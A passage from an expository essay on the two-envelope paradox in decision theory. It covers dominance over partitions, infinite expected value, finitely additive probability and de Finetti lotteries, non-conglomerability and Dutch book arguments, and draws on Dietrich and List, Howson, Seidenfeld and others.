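On Meacham and Weisberg's view, decision theory doesn't rank the two sealed envelopes, so it doesn't even support the obvious judgement that they are equally good. Both have the same infinite expected value, but that doesn't show they are equally good. Dietrich and List (2005) observe in *The Two-Envelope Paradox: An Axiomatic Approach* that adding a dollar to a sealed envelope also leaves its expected value infinite, yet you would surely prefer the envelope with the extra dollar.

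Dietrich and List reach indifference without using expected values. Their principle is that your preferences between gambles should depend only on the possible payoffs and their probabilities. So if each payoff has the same probability in one gamble as in the other, you should be indifferent between them. In Broome's game, A and B are equally likely to be $1, equally likely to be $2, and so on for every amount, so you should be indifferent before you open your envelope. After you open it, you should swap, because the expected values are then finite and the other envelope's is higher. The two recommendations contradict each other only if you add dominance over a partition, which Dietrich and List reject.

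They keep a stricter principle, under which one option is better if you prefer it in every possible state of the world, where a state fixes the contents of both envelopes. This principle explains why you should take the extra dollar. It doesn't support swapping, because "A is $2" covers two states, one in which B is $4 and one in which B is $1, and you would regret swapping in the second. They suggest that the appeal of dominance comes from cases where you are better off whatever happens, whereas in the envelope game you are better off only on average.

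This explains well why dominance seems more secure than it is, but not why the principle works so well in finite games, where "A is $2" also covers more than one state. We still need the arithmetic of infinite sums to explain that.

Dietrich and List also show that the conflict isn't confined to people who maximise expected value. Suppose the amounts can be any fractions between 0 and 1, every combination is possible, and the two envelopes have the same probabilities for each amount. After opening an envelope, someone who judges gambles only by their best possible result would always swap, because the other envelope could hold something closer to 1, while someone who judges only by the worst possible result would always keep the one they opened. Both should be indifferent before opening. The expected values here are finite, so the conflict requires infinite expected utility only if you rank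 options by expected utility, as Rawling assumes.

### The average gain as a forecast

Ackermans identifies the average of 7/12 in Robert Black's game as how favourable you should expect swapping to look once you have seen what is in your envelope, rather than as the expected gain from swapping. You can be certain you will want to swap after looking, and even calculate how strongly you should expect to want to, without having a reason to swap now.

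You need a further rule to get from the forecast to a decision. One candidate, which Arntzenius and two co-authors call Preference Reflection, is that the value you give an option now should match the value you expect to give it later. Ackermans points out that the two can't match on a paradoxical distribution, because the later value has a positive average while the present value is undefined. You therefore have to give up either the rule or the distribution.

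Another candidate rule, from Alan Hájek, is to avoid an option if you are certain that a rational future self will wish you had chosen the other, unless that is true of both options. Ackermans argues that this rule also recommends swapping and is therefore doubtful. But it recommends swapping only if you will see the contents of your original envelope whatever you do. If you will instead open whichever envelope you end up with, you are certain to regret either choice, so the exception applies and the rule gives no advice.

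The last candidate is dominance itself, which Ackermans calls the Expectation Dominance Principle. Because of the paradox, he thinks the principle may not be valid at all, whereas Chalmers hopes to find the conditions under which it holds. Their disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the principle follows from the ordinary averaging formula when expected values are finite. The dispute is about whether to treat it as a rule of rational choice in its own right.

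The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems*, which calls the principle "expectation conglomerability", now presents the restriction on dominance as the standard answer to the infinite case. If the expected value of the envelopes is finite, swapping can't be favourable at every amount. If it is infinite, swapping can be favourable at every amount, but it doesn't follow that swapping has the higher expected value overall, since both envelopes have the same infinite expected value. The entry credits Arntzenius and McCarthy, and also Chalmers, but doesn't mention Rawling, even in the further reading.

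## Can the same failure occur when the prizes are limited?

The same failure can occur with limited prizes if probability is only finitely additive. The prizes in Broome's game can grow without limit, but Rawling's second thesis is that capping them isn't enough to preserve dominance without countable additivity.

### Even odds for every amount

The original switching argument already leads towards finite additivity, because line 3, applied to every possible amount, requires infinitely many equally likely pairs. If you might hold $4, the $2 and $4 pair must be as likely as the $4 and $8 pair, and if you might hold $8, that second pair must be as likely as the $8 and $16 pair. Norton extends this reasoning to every pair.

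Countable additivity rules out giving infinitely many pairs the same probability, because the total has to be 1. The total is zero if each pair has probability zero, and it exceeds 1 if each has the same positive probability. At one in a billion each, for example, the first two billion pairs already add up to 2.

Under finite additivity, each pair can have probability zero even though the host is certain to pick one of them. Any finite number of pairs then has probability zero too, but the probability of an infinite set of pairs doesn't have to equal the sum of their individual probabilities.

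With real money, nobody has such beliefs, if only because no envelope can hold half a cent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. De Finetti asked whether the rules of probability should forbid them. Howson (2024) explains in *Beyond finite additivity* that de Finetti noted everyone allows a uniform distribution over a finite list of lottery tickets, and over a bounded interval such as the numbers from 0 to 1. It seemed odd to forbid one over an infinite list of tickets. Countable additivity forces you to put nearly all your probability on some finite set of tickets, whether or not you have any reason to favour them. Philosophers now call an infinite lottery with equally likely tickets a de Finetti lottery.

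Another way to represent such a lottery is to give each ticket an infinitesimal probability, a positive number smaller than any ordinary fraction. According to Norton, Rawling's 1994 note mentions "non-standard" representations, which could be of either kind.

Crooked Timber's *The point of paradox* (2004) classes the two-envelope problem as a paradox of finitely additive probability. That is right for the version with even odds at every amount, but Broome's game produces the paradox with countably additive probabilities.

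### The lottery in Rawling's 2000 chapter

Rawling's 2000 chapter uses a lottery of this kind, according to *Translation Invariance and Finite Additivity in a Probability Measure* (Gardner and Price, 2002). The host picks a whole number n, with every whole number equally likely, and puts a sum based on n, presumably $2^n$, in the first envelope. A coin toss then decides whether the second envelope gets double or half that sum.

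Gardner and Price cite Gardner's commentary on the chapter for a simpler point about ordinary distributions. As in the coin-flip game, the envelope the host filled second has the advantage, not whichever one you aren't holding.

They also construct a suitable finitely additive probability. The probability of a set of whole numbers is the value that its share of the numbers from 1 to n approaches as n grows. The even numbers get ½. The number 7 gets zero, because it makes up a tenth of the first ten numbers but only a millionth of the first million. The powers of ten also get zero, although there are infinitely many of them.

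Some sets have no defined probability. For example, if a set includes the numbers from 2 to 10, leaves out 11 to 100, includes 101 to 1,000, and so on, the share of numbers included keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11 as you count higher. Other constructions assign a probability to every set of whole numbers.

Gardner and Price propose calculating expected values as limits in the same way. Both envelopes then have infinite expected value, which they take to resolve the paradox. At best this puts the game in the same position as Broome's, and it doesn't help with games whose prizes are small.

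### Conditional probabilities when the condition has probability zero

If every amount has probability zero, the conditional probabilities in the switching argument need a new definition. The usual formula for the probability that B is $8, supposing that A is $4, is

P(B = 8 | A = 4) = P(A = 4 and B = 8) ÷ P(A = 4).

Here the ratio that normally gives a conditional probability is zero divided by zero, which has no value. You therefore have to specify the conditional probabilities separately instead of calculating them from the unconditional ones. De Finetti interpreted them as fair odds for a bet that both sides call off if the condition is false.

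In *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (2023), Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues use a theory of conditional probability by the mathematician Lester Dubins that allows conditions with probability zero. Its main rival, Andrey Kolmogorov's theory, works only if probabilities are countably additive. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that relying on Kolmogorov's theory would therefore beg the question of whether probabilities must be countably additive.

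### A game for one dollar

The following game, which is not Rawling's, illustrates the failure with a small prize. Each envelope contains a whole number drawn from its own de Finetti lottery, and the two draws are independent. You win $1 if you end up with the larger number, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose your number is 1,000,000. The other number is larger unless it is one of the first million whole numbers. Each of those has probability zero, so by finite additivity all million together do too. The other number is therefore larger with probability 1, which makes keeping worth nothing and swapping worth $1. The same reasoning works whatever your number is.

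Now suppose instead that the other number is 1,000,000. Yours is then larger with probability 1, so you should keep it. The same is true for every value of the other number. Dominance therefore favours swapping when we partition by your number and keeping when we partition by the other number. These conclusions can't both be right, because the probabilities that your number is larger and that the other is larger can't add up to more than 1.

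Capping the numbers shows how this comes about.

| Highest possible number | Expected gain from swapping if you hold 3 | Swapping is favourable if you hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 cents | 5 or less |
| 100 | 95 cents | 50 or less |
| 1,000 | 99.5 cents | 500 or less |
| No limit | $1 | any number |

In each capped game, swapping loses on average when your number is in the upper half of the range, and these losses exactly balance the gains. Raising the cap moves the upper half to higher numbers, and with no cap there is no upper half where these losses can occur. In Broome's game, the loss at the top amount had to grow as the cap rose. In this game, no loss is more than $1, but half of the possible numbers lead to a loss.

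The proof that dominance holds for finite partitions used the weighted-average formula. In the two-number game every case has probability zero, so the formula gives both swapping and keeping a value of zero, though by symmetry each should be worth about 50 cents. If probability is countably additive and the prizes are bounded, the formula is correct for any countable partition, and dominance holds. So a cap on utility guarantees dominance only if you also assume countable additivity.

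The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) imagines watching such numbers come out one at a time. Each time, you would be nearly certain that the next number will be bigger, while knowing that many of these judgements will be wrong. One reader replied that this is why such a lottery is impossible.

In a later example from Pruss (2024), you name a number and win if it is at least as high as the one the lottery produces. Any particular number you choose has zero chance of winning, but if you draw your number from a second lottery of the same kind, symmetry gives you at least an even chance. Now suppose the prize is $1 and someone offers you one cent not to play. Before you draw, playing is worth at least 50 cents, yet given any particular number you might draw, you would prefer the cent.

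### Dubins's example

Howson discusses at length an example by Dubins that doesn't use conditions with probability zero, which you could blame for the earlier results. A fair coin decides how the host draws a whole number. On heads, the host uses a de Finetti lottery. On tails, 1 has probability ½, 2 has probability ¼, 3 has probability ⅛, and so on. You see the number but not the coin.

Suppose the number is 3. Its probability was ⅛ if the coin landed tails and zero if it landed heads, so you should be certain that the coin landed tails. The ordinary formula is enough because the overall probability of drawing a 3 is 1/16. Every other number leads to the same conclusion. Before you look, you think heads and tails are equally likely, but you also know that looking will make you certain of tails.

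A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 50 cents before you see the number. Once you see the number, whatever it is, the ticket is worth nothing, so you would rather have one cent. Dominance then implies that you should prefer the cent from the start. The ticket's owner also has a motive to pay not to see the number, and *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers* lists "paying not to see data" among the peculiar consequences of finite additivity.

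De Finetti answered that such surprises are inevitable when we move from the finite to the infinite, and that they seem paradoxical only until we get used to them. He also suggested a better way to bet on the coin using a threshold, such as betting on tails if the number is 10 or less and on heads if it is higher. You then lose only if the coin lands tails and the number is above 10, which has a probability of 1/2,048. If you instead always bet on what you are certain of after looking, you bet on tails every time and lose half the time. Howson agrees that the threshold strategy is sound but thinks it hides a real inconsistency in the beliefs.

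Rawling claims only that failures of this kind exist, but a 1984 theorem by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, which Howson cites, shows that they are hard to avoid. According to the theorem, under quite general conditions, every probability that is finitely but not countably additive, and takes infinitely many values, is non-conglomerable over some countable partition. This means that an event can have a probability above some level in every case of the partition but an overall probability below that level. For a bet that pays $1 or nothing, the expected value in dollars is the probability of winning, so dominance fails as well.

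### Should probability be countably additive?

Rawling's thesis is conditional, so it doesn't commit him to finite additivity. But anyone who wants to keep dominance for limited prizes needs a reason to require countable additivity.

The best-known argument for countable additivity uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In a de Finetti lottery, you should be willing to give away a bet that pays $1 if a particular ticket wins, because you give that ticket probability zero. If you give away one such bet for every ticket, you are certain to owe $1. De Finetti replied that only finite sets of bets count, because assuming that infinitely many fair bets make a fair package already assumes countable additivity.

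Rawling cites a 1983 article on this subject, Seidenfeld and Schervish's "A Conflict Between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book". Seidenfeld and colleagues now give a recipe for turning any failure of conglomerability into a sure loss. In Dubins's example, you might pay 45 cents, a good price, for the ticket that pays $1 on heads. For each number, you also agree to pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, with the deal cancelled unless that number comes up. Each deal looks favourable, but exactly one of the conditional deals goes ahead, so you pay $1.40 in total and get $1 back.

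They think arguments of this kind prove too much, so they don't conclude that finite additivity is irrational. Suppose someone picks a point between 0 and 1 from a uniform distribution, which countable additivity allows. Each point has probability zero, so giving away a $1 bet on any one point counts as fair, but giving away a bet on every point makes you certain to owe $1. Avoiding that loss would require complete additivity, under which the union of any collection of probability-zero events, however large, also has probability zero. Complete additivity would rule out every continuous distribution. They also cite a theorem that, on Dubins's theory, countably additive probabilities are non-conglomerable over some uncountable partition unless they are completely additive, so even countable additivity doesn't guarantee dominance over every infinite partition.

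Seidenfeld and colleagues argue mainly against Kenny Easwaran, who thinks there are good reasons to require countable additivity but nothing stronger. He argues, among other things, that you shouldn't assign probabilities to the cases of a partition if some other assignment gives every case a higher probability. A de Finetti lottery breaks this rule because it gives every ticket probability zero, while the sequence ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on gives every ticket more. Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that the rule amounts to countable additivity for numerical probabilities, but they object that in some settings, such as the sentences of propositional logic, no probability satisfies it, although finitely additive ones exist.

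Colin Howson changed his mind about how to deal with Dubins's example. In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), he defended de Finetti's rejection of countable additivity and gave up conditionalisation as a general rule. Conditionalisation is the rule that your new probabilities after learning a fact should be your old probabilities conditional on it. In his posthumous 2024 article, he called giving it up "a strategy of despair" and blamed the lottery instead.

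Howson proposes a new rule, C-minus, under which if each claim in an infinite list has probability 1, then so does the claim that they are all true. In a de Finetti lottery, each ticket has probability 1 of losing, so by C-minus the probability that every ticket loses would also be 1. Since one ticket must win, C-minus rules out the lottery. C-minus is weaker than countable additivity, and Howson leaves open whether to adopt the stronger rule.

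C-minus rules out the two-number game, but it doesn't fully restore dominance for limited prizes. Suppose the host draws a number as in Dubins's example, and you assign probabilities only to claims about the number, not to claims about the coin. Every number has a positive probability, so any claim that excludes a number has a probability below 1, and C-minus is satisfied. A ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd wins half the time on heads and two thirds of the time on tails, so it is worth about 58 cents. If you divide the numbers into the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, the odd number in each pair is twice as likely as the even one, so the ticket is worth about 67 cents given any pair. If you relied on dominance, you would therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket worth about 58.
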